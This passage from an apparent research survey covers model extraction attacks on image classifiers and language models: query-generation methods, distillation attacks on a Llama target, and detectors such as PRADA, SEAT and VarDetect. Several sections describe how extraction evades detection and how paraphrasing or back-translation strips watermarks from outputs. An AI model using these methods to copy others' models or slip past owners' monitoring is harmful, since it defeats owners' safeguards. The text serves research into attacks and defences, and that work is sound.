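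Pre-training can also bring back data overlap. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber point to an earlier experiment in which the substitute was pre-trained on a dataset that overlapped with the target's training data, so it had already trained on some of that data before the extractor sent any queries.

### Matching architectures

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a ResNet-34 substitute copied a SimpleNet target better than a SimpleNet substitute did (91.95% against 90.61%). Only the ResNet-34 started from ImageNet weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training.

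A fairer test used pre-trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 substitutes to copy the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch. With 1,000 queries, the ResNet-18 reached higher fidelity than the ResNet-34 (82.5% against 78.7%), although its architecture differed from the target's. With 45,000 queries, the two were almost level, at 93.4% and 93.5%. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber argue that the substitute's size should suit the amount and difficulty of the extractor's data, regardless of the target's architecture.

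Architecture may matter more to someone who wants to rehearse an attack. The usual measure is transferability, the share of inputs altered to fool the substitute that also fool the target. Oliynyk and colleagues cite earlier work in which a substitute with the same architecture as the target led to higher transferability. They also found that papers measure transferability with different methods and very different sizes of alteration, so the scores can't be compared across papers.

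The bird extractor doesn't know the target's architecture, so its substitute can't be a ResNet-34. The laboratory uses a ResNet-18, the most common substitute in the survey, and trains it from scratch.

### Baselines and reporting

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing a new attack with the best earlier attacks under an identical threat model, and then removing its components one at a time to see which help. If the bird attack uses a strategy to select its queries, for example, the laboratory should also run it with 8,000 photographs chosen at random.

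As another baseline, the laboratory can train the same ResNet-18 without the target, using the same 8,000 photographs labeled with their true species names. If this model is as accurate as the substitute, the target's outputs were no better for training than ordinary labels. They would still be useful to an extractor who has no labels, but the result would not show that the substitute had captured anything special about the target.

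The paper should then state:

- where the extractor's data came from, and any overlap with the target's training or test data
- what the target returned
- both architectures, and whether the extractor knew the target's
- whether the target, the substitute or any image generator was pre-trained, and on what
- the full query count
- the target's accuracy, and the substitute's accuracy and fidelity on the same test set.

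Oliynyk and colleagues also ask researchers to publish their code, to test attacks against defences designed for the same threat model, and to report attacks and defences that failed.

### Serving a language model as the target

Most laboratories cannot train a large language model, so they download an open-weight model, which is one whose parameters the developer has published. They load it onto their own graphics processors with a serving program, which accepts requests over a network and returns text. If the program uses the same request format as a commercial API, attack code written for that API needs little more than a new address to run against the local model.

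The 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* follows this design. It used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the target in attack experiments and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in defence experiments, serving both through OpenAI-compatible interfaces. The extractor received only text. The server always chose the most likely next token, which largely removes random variation between answers, and capped each answer at 1,536 tokens.

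The query pool held 100,000 prompts in a fixed random order. Four-fifths were real users' requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the rest were questions from eleven public datasets. For query budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the study took that many prompts from the start of the pool, so each larger set contained the smaller ones. Attacks that choose from the fixed pool also trained on the same recorded answers, so chance differences in the target's output could not favour one of them.

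One attack generates its own queries, including follow-ups to the target's earlier answers, and all of them counted toward its query budget. A budget of 1,000 covered 3 seed questions, 498 questions made from templates and 499 follow-ups.

A laboratory that borrows a target no longer controls the training data. The benchmark excluded any prompt that exactly matched a test question, ignoring case and spacing. This filter misses reworded questions, and it can't show whether the original training data of the target or the substitute included the test questions. For five of the six tests of ability, the query pool also contains training questions from the same dataset. Part of the extractor's data for those tests is therefore close to what would be called "original" data in work on image classifiers.

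The substitutes also had an advantage that someone copying a closed commercial model may not have. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, smaller models from the same families as the targets, which probably shared much of the targets' design and training data. Pairing the Llama target with a Qwen substitute would be a simple way to test how much this matters.

### Toolkits

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.extraction* module offers three ready-made attacks for image classifiers and other neural networks. Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets train a substitute on the target's answers, and the user sets the number of queries and whether the substitute may use probabilities. The default is one query, so both attacks need a higher setting to be useful. The third attack, Functionally Equivalent Extraction, is Jagielski and colleagues' method for two-layer ReLU networks.

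The toolbox is still used and maintained. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists version 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest and counts about 28,000 downloads in 30 days. The repository listing *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* shows a code change in December 2025. But all three extraction attacks come from papers of 2018 and 2019, and the release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* list no additions on extraction. Stopping only these three attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

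Other tools are more specialized. LabRAI's *PyGIP* provides attacks and defences for graph neural networks, which work on data about linked items, such as the members of a social network. The code for the 2026 language-model benchmark is public under the name MEA-Bench. Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven Has Left the Nest* (2020) presented an earlier toolkit that let users combine the query generator from one published attack with the sampling method from another. The public repository for *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* links to papers, code and benchmarks for newer attacks.

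### What a stand-in lacks

A commercial image service may resize, crop or compress a photograph before the model processes it, and customers may never learn how. This preprocessing should have little effect on results for ordinary photographs, but it might disrupt queries that depend on tiny changes to pixels, such as those that probe the boundary between two classes. In the laboratory, the extractor often has the target's exact preprocessing code, which makes such queries look more reliable than they would be in practice.

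With no rate limit, the bird extractor can send its 10,000 queries in minutes. On a service that allowed 500 a day, it would need 20 days, during which the owner could update the model or notice the traffic.

Researchers can make a local target more like a real service by hiding its preprocessing from the extractor, capping daily queries and swapping in a retrained target halfway through. These additions take little work, and an attack that still worked would be more convincing, though the researchers would be guessing at what real services do.

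Scale is harder to reproduce in a stand-in target. None of the 47 papers attacked a vision transformer or any of the other advanced designs that Oliynyk and colleagues list as leading on CIFAR-10. The images are also small, and it is unclear whether data-free attacks that need 100 queries per training image on CIFAR-10 would work at all on high-resolution photographs. The language-model benchmark used targets from 2024 with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

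## How query inputs are made and how well extraction works

Almost any query inputs will work for extracting a logistic regression model, because each answer gives a usable equation for finding the model's parameters. To copy a large neural network, the extractor usually trains a substitute on the network's answers, and the substitute mostly learns how the target treats inputs like those in the query set. Two experiments with the same target and query budget can therefore give very different results if one extractor sends noise and the other sends photographs.

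Researchers introduced the basic methods for making image queries between 2017 and 2021. Since then, they have mostly studied why those methods worked and whether the extractor gains anything by using them.

### Noise and altered seed images

The easiest input to make is an image in which every pixel has a random value. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov et al., 2023) tested such images on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy, with a limit of 50,000 queries, the size of the target's training set. Extraction worked much less well with noise than with real photographs from other datasets. A likely reason is that a network trained on photographs puts most noise images into the same few classes, so its answers reveal little about the boundaries between classes.

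Papernot and colleagues (2017) started from a small set of real images and altered them. Suppose the target labels a seed image "3". The extractor works out how the substitute's score for "3" would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. It then adds a fixed step, say 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, to each pixel where brightening would raise the score, and subtracts the same step where brightening would lower it. The extractor sends the new image to the target, stores the answer and retrains the substitute. Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds.

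The substitute was meant for rehearsing attacks on the target, so it needed decision boundaries that roughly matched the target's more than it needed high accuracy. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) describes extraction attacks of this kind as effective against simple models and notes that complex ones had received little attention. One weakness is that an altered image still looks much like its seed, so a few seeds cover only a small part of what the target can recognize.

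### Unrelated photographs

Knockoff Nets (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) needs no images from the target's domain. The extractor collects ordinary photographs, sends them to the target and fine-tunes a pre-trained network to reproduce the target's confidence scores. Given a photograph of a teapot, a traffic-sign classifier still returns a score for every sign, and those scores depend on the same internal features it uses for real signs.

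Atli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, 100 from each of its 1,000 classes. Their targets and substitutes were all ResNet-34 networks that started from ImageNet weights. The last two columns give the accuracies that the original paper reported on the datasets both papers used.

| Target's task | Target | Substitute | Target, original paper | Substitute, original paper |
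|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species (CUBS) | 77.2% | 70.9% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| Eye disease in retina images, 5 classes | 71.1% | 53.5% | 58.1% | 47.7% |
| 43 traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.1% | 94.8% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | – | – |

The replication largely succeeded. In four of the five cases, the substitute kept more than 90% of the target's accuracy. In the fifth, the retina classifier, it kept 75%, compared with 82% in the original paper.

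Some of these "unrelated" photographs show the same kinds of objects as the Caltech images, since 42% of the Caltech classes also appear in ImageNet. The traffic-sign result is better evidence for the attack because that dataset shares no classes with ImageNet.

Extraction also depends on which photographs the extractor sends. When Atli and colleagues used retina images as queries against the other four targets, the substitutes' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%. Even a collection that works well overall can cover some classes poorly. Few of the ImageNet photographs led the CIFAR-10 target to answer "horse", and the substitute recognized only 79% of horses, compared with the target's 96%, while the gap for ships was four points.

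### Selected and generated images

An extractor with many photographs but a small query budget can choose which ones to send. ActiveThief, by Pal and colleagues (2020), first queries the target with a random batch and trains a substitute on the answers. It then ranks the remaining photographs by how uncertain the substitute is about them. It sends a photograph scored 51% cat and 49% dog before one scored 99% cat, because the target's answer is more likely to correct the substitute. It repeats the training, ranking and querying until the budget runs out.

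The idea is the same as in the proofs for linear classifiers, where choosing inputs cut the number of queries from about 1,000 to 10. Savings that large are unlikely for an image classifier. The proofs assume the extractor can create any input it needs, but with a fixed pool of photographs it can only use the closest one available. A network with a complicated boundary also has no single crossing point to search for.

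Truong and colleagues (2021) made their queries without any photographs by training a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into images on which the substitute and the target disagree. The substitute then learns to agree with the target on those images, and the generator learns to produce images that cause new disagreements.

Improving an image requires information about how small changes to its pixels would change the target's answer. The extractor can't calculate this without the target's parameters and has to estimate it from additional queries, so the method needs many of them. Shafran and colleagues gave the attack 20 million queries against their CIFAR-10 target, or 400 for every image in the target's training set. Those queries would cost $10,000 at Google's old minimum price. They report that the attack works far better than random noise but that its success drops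 dramatically with fewer queries.

### Where Knockoff Nets weakens

Atli and colleagues also tested Knockoff Nets under less favourable conditions, first by replacing the pre-trained targets with small networks trained from scratch. The substitute's accuracy fell to 54.5% on traffic signs, compared with 91.5% for the new target, and to 61.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.5%.

They attribute this to the difference in architecture, but another of their results suggests that pre-training mattered more. A VGG16 substitute, whose design is quite different from a ResNet's, still reached 90.1% and 82.9% when copying the two ResNet-34 targets. All of those networks had started from ImageNet weights, unlike the small targets. The small targets were also less accurate, so the whole drop can't be attributed to one cause based on this experiment.

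Shared pre-training seems to matter less when the extractor has better images. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a pre-trained substitute closely copied a target trained from scratch, using real CIFAR-10 photographs.

Atli and colleagues then removed the confidence scores and returned only labels.

| Target | Classes | Substitute, all scores | Substitute, labels only | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
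| Bird species | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% | 36.8 |
| Caltech objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% | 26.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% | 17.5 |
| Retina images | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 4.6 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.8 |

Their explanation is that a label leaves out more information when there are more classes. That fits the two targets with 200 or more classes, but CIFAR-10 lost far more than traffic signs did, despite having about a quarter as many classes. The "all scores" figures are lower than in the replication for four of the targets (71.1% against 88.2% for CIFAR-10) and higher for the retina classifier (59.3% against 53.5%). The paper doesn't explain why, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

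In a further test, they assumed that the owner recognized every unrelated photograph and shuffled the scores returned for it. The traffic-sign substitute's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 18.8%, and the CIFAR-10 substitute's from 88.2% to 2.88%, which is worse than random guessing. Knockoff Nets works only if the target returns unaltered scores for photographs that no ordinary customer would submit.

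An extractor who knows the task can avoid all of this by collecting images of the right kind. Atli and colleagues consider such an extractor realistic because public datasets, search engines and data vendors provide unlabelled images on almost any subject. They conclude that this extractor could copy complex models while looking like an ordinary customer.

### What the extractor saves

Shafran and colleagues agree that extraction works best with the right images, but they draw the opposite conclusion about the threat, because they think someone who already has enough of these images has little reason to steal the model.

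The extractor received different shares of the target's own training images. With 10% of them, the CIFAR-10 substitute reached 79.21% accuracy, and with 50% it reached 92.09%, about three and a half points below the target. In the same test on MNLI, a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the substitutes reached 77.85% and 81.94%, respectively, compared with 83.64% for the target.

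Shafran and colleagues then trained the same substitutes on the true labels, without using the target. Accuracy was nearly the same as with the target's answers, and the substitutes didn't learn any faster from those answers. Accuracy also changed little when the target returned labels instead of all its scores. They conclude that the target only saved the extractor the work of labelling.

The design made that result likely, because a target's labels for its own training images are nearly all correct. Its confidence scores for those images are also usually close to 100%, so they add little information. New images from the same source would be a fairer test. The conclusion about accuracy would probably hold, since a target that is right 95% of the time would return mostly correct labels.

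Other images helped substantially only when the extractor had few of the training images. Shafran and colleagues filled the rest of the query budget with noise, with photographs from other datasets or, in a separate setting with 20 million queries, with images from a generator. The additional queries improved accuracy by up to 50% for an extractor with 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% for one with half of them.

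This also helps reconcile the two papers' findings on confidence scores. Removing the scores lowered Knockoff Nets' results by up to 37 points but made almost no difference to an extractor that had the target's training images. If the classes are bird species, a label describes a picture of a sparrow fairly completely. For a picture of a teapot, the label is arbitrary, and most of the useful information is in how the target divided its scores among the classes. Shafran and colleagues likewise found that the scores helped somewhat when the queries were very different from the target's data and the extractor had few real examples.

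To test why unrelated images work, they built a target that returned the original classifier's real answer when that classifier was confident about an image. Otherwise, the target returned a fake answer that looked plausible and was consistent between similar images. Unrelated queries then helped much less, and the substitute's accuracy fell to about what an extractor would get without additional queries, or lower.

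Suppose, for example, that a single straight line separates two classes everywhere. Two points on the line are enough to find it, even if both lie far from the inputs that customers send. If the boundary instead follows a different line on either side of the region that customers use, it has three lines and the extractor needs six points. With two different lines on each side, it has five lines and the extractor needs ten points. An extractor who knows which region matters needs only two points in both cases.

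This experiment shows that success with unrelated images depends on a property of the target that an owner could change. It doesn't refute the 94.8% on traffic signs, because ordinary classifiers don't give fake answers. Shafran and colleagues present the two-part target as a benchmark and say it should not count as a defence.

Their economic argument is weaker. They suggest that paying people for labels may often be cheaper than querying the target, except for medical images. But a query cost a twentieth of a cent at Google's old minimum price, and human labellers would have to charge that little per image to match it. Some services charge much more, but it isn't clear that human labels are usually cheaper.

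The argument also applies only to a thief who wants an accurate model. Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy but not fidelity, and someone rehearsing an attack needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target. True labels contain no information about those mistakes. An experiment could test this by training one model on the target's answers and another on true labels, using the same new images, and comparing how often each repeats the target's errors.

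The experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better* support the central claim about data, since replacing real photographs with artificial ones reduced the substitute's fidelity far more than changing its architecture did. The returns from additional queries also diminished quickly, with the ResNet-18 substitute gaining only 11 points of fidelity from 45 times as many queries.

### Text queries

Extraction is easier with text because the substitute can start from a language model that has already been trained on the language. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna and colleagues (2020) extracted classifiers built on the language model BERT by sending them nonsensical strings of words.

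Shafran and colleagues compared three kinds of text in their MNLI experiment: random strings of letters, real words in random order, and real sentences from Wikipedia. The random letters did much worse than the other two. The two-part target with fake answers was also less effective against real words and real sentences. Shafran and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between these inputs and the task's own data. Even in random order, English words are closer to a real query than random pixels are to a photograph.

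Those targets were classifiers, whereas a chatbot returns text, so the substitute can learn from hundreds of tokens in one answer. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, the 2026 benchmark with a 70-billion-parameter Llama target, 1,000 answers of up to 1,536 tokens could provide about 1.5 million tokens. Query counts for chatbots and image classifiers are therefore hardly comparable.

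### Six attacks on one language model

The benchmark compared six attacks, using the same target and the same 8-billion-parameter Llama substitute for each. Accuracy is the average score on six public tests, including school mathematics, science and general knowledge. Fidelity is how closely the substitute's answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts match the target's in meaning. The benchmark measured this with BERTScore, rescaled so that identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score about 0. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one.

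| Attack | How the substitute learns | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | starts as the SeqKD substitute, then learns to prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | imitates the target's full answers | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | puts prompts into templates and imitates only the extracted answer | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
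| QEDKS | writes its own questions and follow-ups, then imitates the full answers | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | writes candidate answers and learns by comparing them with the target's | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | learns to fool a second network that tells its answers from the target's | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

These results are for 1,000 queries. The top three attacks are nearly tied on accuracy, but Model Leeching's fidelity is far lower because its substitute learned to give only answers, while the target's responses include explanations. QEDKS has the highest fidelity but not the highest accuracy, and its generated questions are easier for query detectors to recognize.

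The attacks differ more on individual tests than on average. GAD was the best attack on the mathematics test, at 86.05%, but the worst on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it scored 35.10% and guessing would give 25%. Model Leeching was the best on MMLU, at 63.35%, and the worst on the mathematics test, at 77.48%.

The elaborate methods weren't worth their added complexity here. LoRD and GAD did worse on average than plain imitation, and SODA beat SeqKD by only 0.02 points. The benchmark used a single random seed for extraction and gives no error ranges, so differences of less than a point probably mean little. For example, the mathematics test has 1,319 questions, so a score of 85% has a standard error of about one point from chance alone.

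Four of the attacks also ran with smaller and larger budgets.

| Attack | Accuracy: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

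Increasing the number of queries a hundredfold improved accuracy only for SODA, and by just 0.6 points. It also made SeqKD's answers much less similar to the target's, which is surprising because SeqKD trains the substitute to imitate those answers. The substitute's output had become more repetitive, with its repetition score rising from 0.12 to 0.46.

The accuracy figure barely changed despite this collapse. In five of the six tests, the substitute writes nothing. The researchers only check which listed option it assigns the highest probability, so a model can do well on those tests and still be useless as a chatbot.

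The decline is also weak evidence that large budgets don't help extractors, because the benchmark used fixed training settings, did not tune its adapter (the small set of added parameters it trained) for different budgets, and always kept the final version of the substitute. A real extractor would notice the repetition and change the settings or go back to an earlier version.

### The missing baseline

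The benchmark's results tables do not give the target's accuracy or the 8-billion-parameter substitute's accuracy before extraction. The substitute was already a capable chatbot that its developer had trained for the same kinds of task, so without its starting accuracy, no one can tell how much of the 61% came from the target.

The 100-query results suggest that the target contributed little. SeqKD made one pass through its examples and updated the parameters once per 32 examples, so 100 queries led to at most four small updates. Those can hardly have changed the model, yet it scored 60.70%. All four attacks also had almost the same fidelity and repetition with 100 queries, despite training in different ways. If the untrained substitute would have scored about 60.7%, then with 1,000 queries the best attack raised the score by less than half a point and the worst lowered it by about five points.

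The other pair of models in the benchmark is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen target and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen substitute. For this pair, one table does include the untrained substitute. The table comes from a test of whether an owner can recognize a stolen copy, and it reports fidelity in the ordinary sense, which is the share of 508 multiple-choice questions on which each model chose the same answer as the target.

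| Model | Same answer as the target |
|---|---|
| Substitute before extraction | 27.8% |
| After SeqKD, 1,000 queries | 25.2% |
| After SODA, 1,000 queries | 25.4% |
| After QEDKS, 1,000 queries | 46.7% |
| The developer's own chat version of the same 7-billion-parameter model | 70.5% |

SeqKD and SODA made no detectable difference to agreement with the target, since a two-point change on 508 questions could be chance. QEDKS raised agreement by 19 points. But the developer's chat version, which wasn't used in the extraction, agreed with the target far more than any of the copies did, probably because the same company trained both. Downloading the chat version would therefore have given an extractor a closer match to this target.

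QEDKS also had the highest accuracy of these three attacks on the Qwen pair, at 63.34% against about 57.6% for the other two, although it trailed them on the Llama pair. Its questions may explain the higher accuracy, but so may its more intensive training, which used two passes over the data instead of one and a learning rate ten times as high as SeqKD's. Running SeqKD with QEDKS's settings would separate the two explanations.

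The lack of a baseline also makes it hard to interpret the benchmark's tests of defences that alter the target's answers to make them worse training material. One such defence, antidistillation sampling, lowered QEDKS's accuracy from 63.34% to 59.83% but SeqKD's only from 57.62% to 56.79%. The smaller drop could mean that the defence failed against SeqKD, or that SeqKD had learned almost nothing from the unaltered answers and so there was almost no learning to prevent.

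Other defences hide a statistical mark in the answers so the owner can later recognize a copy. Extractors can try to remove the mark by rewriting the answers before training. When the researchers translated the answers into French and back, the substitute's accuracy fell by 5 to 11 points, depending on the defence. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by less than four points but roughly halved fidelity.

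*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, a study by the company CTGT (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), uses a different control. Yu and colleagues trained models for financial reasoning on the outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the models improved. But a model trained on its own outputs reached the same score as one trained on the stronger teacher's outputs. Without this comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the teacher.

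Yu and colleagues also checked whether the models they trained on DeepSeek's outputs had picked up behaviour they had not set out to copy. On 76 pairs of questions, DeepSeek's model was 45 percentage points more censored on topics sensitive in China than on matched controls. The models trained on its outputs stayed at the level of the original American model. A substitute can learn from a target in one domain without resembling it in another, so a fidelity score applies only to the kind of input on which researchers measured it.

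### Learning from hidden reasoning

Before answering, reasoning models produce a long chain of intermediate steps, which the provider can hide. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal experiment on how much these hidden steps help someone copy a model's cybersecurity skills. OpenAI controlled both the teacher and the student, so it could provide data that an outside extractor normally couldn't get.

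Every training run started from the same pre-trained student. In the baseline condition, the student learned from the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use, all of which a user can see. In the other, it had access to the teacher's exact reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the teacher worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI was concerned that skills learned from such harmless work might also help an attacker.

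After the first round of fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. Both students then received further training, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies as reinforcement learning. It reports that the advantage persisted when the student could use more computation to answer. But according to OKDIARIO, the exact-reasoning student stayed ahead only at the highest level of computation tested, and the student trained on visible content did better at lower levels.

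One possible explanation is that the exact reasoning taught the student to think at greater length, which helps only if it is allowed enough output to finish. Because both students learned from the teacher, the study measures only the extra value of the hidden steps. Measuring how much the visible answers taught would require a third student with the same further training but no teacher. OpenAI takes the results to suggest that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive skills. That is reasonable if the extractor can run the copy at full length, but the visible answers were the better training material for a copy that has to keep its output short.

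## Detection experiments on image-classifier traffic

An attacker trying to extract an image classifier may query it with noise, altered seed images or unrelated photographs, all of which look different from what most customers would send. Since 2018, researchers have built detectors that try to catch extraction by this difference. In the experiments below, the researchers composed all of the traffic themselves instead of using real customers' queries, and their choices can affect the results as much as the detector's design.

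### How researchers compose the traffic

The benign traffic usually consists of test images from the same dataset as the target's training images. Some experiments add images from a related dataset or from classes absent from the target's training data. For the extraction traffic, researchers run a published attack and save its queries. They usually set the alarm threshold using only benign traffic, to keep false alarms low, and then measure how much of the extraction traffic triggers an alarm.

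Experiments normally treat each account as one user. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines a user as a single account that belongs to one person. Except in evasion tests, each window therefore contains only benign or only extraction queries (ρ = 1), which is the easiest case for a detector.

Query order matters for some detectors. Juuti and colleagues replayed each attack's queries one at a time in their original order, because PRADA responds to changes within a stream. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, studied the effect of window size using randomly chosen images, so order was not a factor.

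Researchers also disagree about which images are benign. Juuti and colleagues counted clients who sent random pixels as benign, to show that PRADA does not depend on a particular kind of image. Pal and colleagues treated random pixels as an attack. For a classifier of German traffic signs, Juuti and colleagues used Belgian signs as benign traffic, while Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, used a Chinese collection of signs as extraction traffic. A detector could do well in one experiment and badly in another just because the labels differ.

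### PRADA

PRADA keeps a separate record for each client and goes through these steps for every query:

1. The target classifies the new image, for example as a "3".
2. PRADA measures the distance from this image to the client's stored earlier images that the target also classified as "3", and adds the smallest distance to a list. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.
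3. To save memory, PRADA stores the new image only if its distance exceeds a cutoff, which is roughly the average for the stored images of that class minus one standard deviation.
4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA removes any that are over three standard deviations from the mean. It then applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, which gives a number W between 0 and 1. The closer the distances are to a normal distribution (a bell curve), the closer W is to 1.
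5. If W is below a threshold δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

The method relies on the geometric result that distances between random points in a bounded space are close to normally distributed. Juuti and colleagues expected distances between ordinary queries to follow a similar distribution. But an extractor who alters seed images by a fixed step produces many nearly identical distances.

Here are three invented clients with ten distances each.

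| Client | Distances in order | W |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 7, 5, 9, 6, 8, 10, 7, 4, 8, 6 | 0.98 |
| Extractor with three seeds, then altered images | 6, 9, 7, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.66 |
| Extractor with unrelated photographs | 17, 15, 19, 16, 18, 20, 17, 14, 18, 16 | 0.98 |

With δ at 0.95, only the second client triggers an alarm. The third client's distances are all 10 higher than the first client's, but W is the same because it depends only on the shape of the distribution. PRADA therefore can't recognize unrelated photographs by how far apart they are.

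To measure false positives, Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 benign clients, who each sent 6,000 randomly picked images. Clients of a handwritten-digit classifier sent MNIST digits, US Postal Service digits or random pixels, and clients of a traffic-sign classifier sent German signs, Belgian signs or random pixels. The researchers divided each client's queries into 120 blocks of 50 and counted each block with at least one alarm as a false positive.

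They also simulated a car driving toward road signs. This client sent 207 sequences of 30 pictures, and each sequence showed one sign at decreasing distances.

The last four columns of the next table give the number of queries each attack made before the alarm. Tramèr's attack starts with random images and then searches along lines for the class boundary. Papernot's attack alters real seed images. Two variants by Juuti and colleagues are T-RND, which pushes each image toward a randomly chosen class, and Color, which changes the image's colours.

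| Target | δ | False positive rate | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | – |
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, without the driving sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

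These counts mostly reflect when each attack changed its method. The attacks that alter seed images began doing so after about 100 queries on digits and 430 on traffic signs, and Tramèr's attack began its line search after 5,000. Most alarms came soon afterward. An attacker with more real seed images would probably have gone undetected for longer.

T-RND escaped detection at the lower thresholds because its large steps happened to produce distances like those between natural traffic signs. Raising δ to 0.94 exposed it but also caused many false alarms on the driving sequences, in which 30 similar pictures arrive in a row. The 0.1% in the last row excludes these sequences. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

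The false positive rate also looks small because it is counted per block. At 0.6% per block, a client with 120 blocks would have 0.7 blocks falsely flagged on average. An owner who closed accounts at the first alarm could therefore lose far more than 0.6% of customers.

Unlike these four attacks, Knockoff Nets relies entirely on natural photographs. *D-ADD* (2025), a longer paper on Mei and colleagues' detector, shows that PRADA's distances looked much the same for Knockoff Nets queries as for benign ones.

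Yao and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran PRADA on batches of 500 queries against four targets. PRADA flagged 97% to 100% of batches made from altered seeds but at most 39% of batches of natural photographs. On CIFAR-10, it also flagged 36% of benign batches. It flagged no batches of 50, but this means little because PRADA doesn't run its test until it has more than 100 distances.

### SEAT

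In *SEAT*, Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) also look for suspicious similarity among queries, but they compare the outputs of an encoder, a network that converts each image into a list of numbers, instead of raw pixels. They train the encoder on deliberately altered images, a method called adversarial training, so that it can recognize an image and its altered version as similar.

Yao and colleagues built a version of SEAT from the target network and tested it on the same four targets. With 500 queries per batch, its true positive rate was:

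- 69% to 91% for altered seed images
- 75% to 90% for generated images
- 0% to 65% for natural photographs.

The false positive rate was between 0% and 4%. The 0% came from a face classifier that the extractor queried with photographs of other faces. A detector that looks for similar queries could plausibly be weak here, because photographs of different people include few near-copies. With 50 queries per batch, SEAT caught at most 43% of the batches from any attack. However, Yao and colleagues were comparing SEAT with their own detector and may not have tuned SEAT as carefully as its designers would have.

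### VarDetect

VarDetect, by Pal and colleagues, compares an account's queries with the target's training images. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code (here 32 numbers) and reconstructs the image from it. Pal and colleagues trained the network to put the codes for the target's training images in one region and those for noisy versions of them in another. They didn't need examples of attack traffic.

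VarDetect keeps the last 100 queries from each account and measures how far their codes are from those of the training images. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which transforms both sets of codes to capture more than their averages, then compares the averages of the transformed sets. The result is close to zero when the two sets come from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues later made a similar comparison between batches of text queries.

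The test used classifiers of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. Pal and colleagues simulated benign users with unfamiliar images by leaving half of the classes out of training and drawing these users' queries only from the omitted classes. The extractors sent random pixels, altered seeds or ImageNet photographs.

| Target | Tested thresholds that flagged every attack and neither benign user |
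|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 |
| House numbers | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| Traffic signs | 0.5 |

The traffic-sign classifier had the narrowest range of workable thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect flagged the customer with unfamiliar signs, and at 1.0 it missed the user sending ImageNet photographs. The results show only whether each type of user triggered an alarm, so they don't give a false positive rate.

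Pal and colleagues also measured how much an extractor could learn if VarDetect blocked the account at the first alarm. On traffic signs, the accuracy of the substitute trained on ImageNet photographs fell from 93.96% to 6.74%. Attacks that altered seed images still produced substitutes with 54.07% accuracy on traffic signs and 75.50% on clothing, compared with 90.44% and 84.66% without blocking. These attacks probably still worked because they start with real images of traffic signs or clothing, which look benign.

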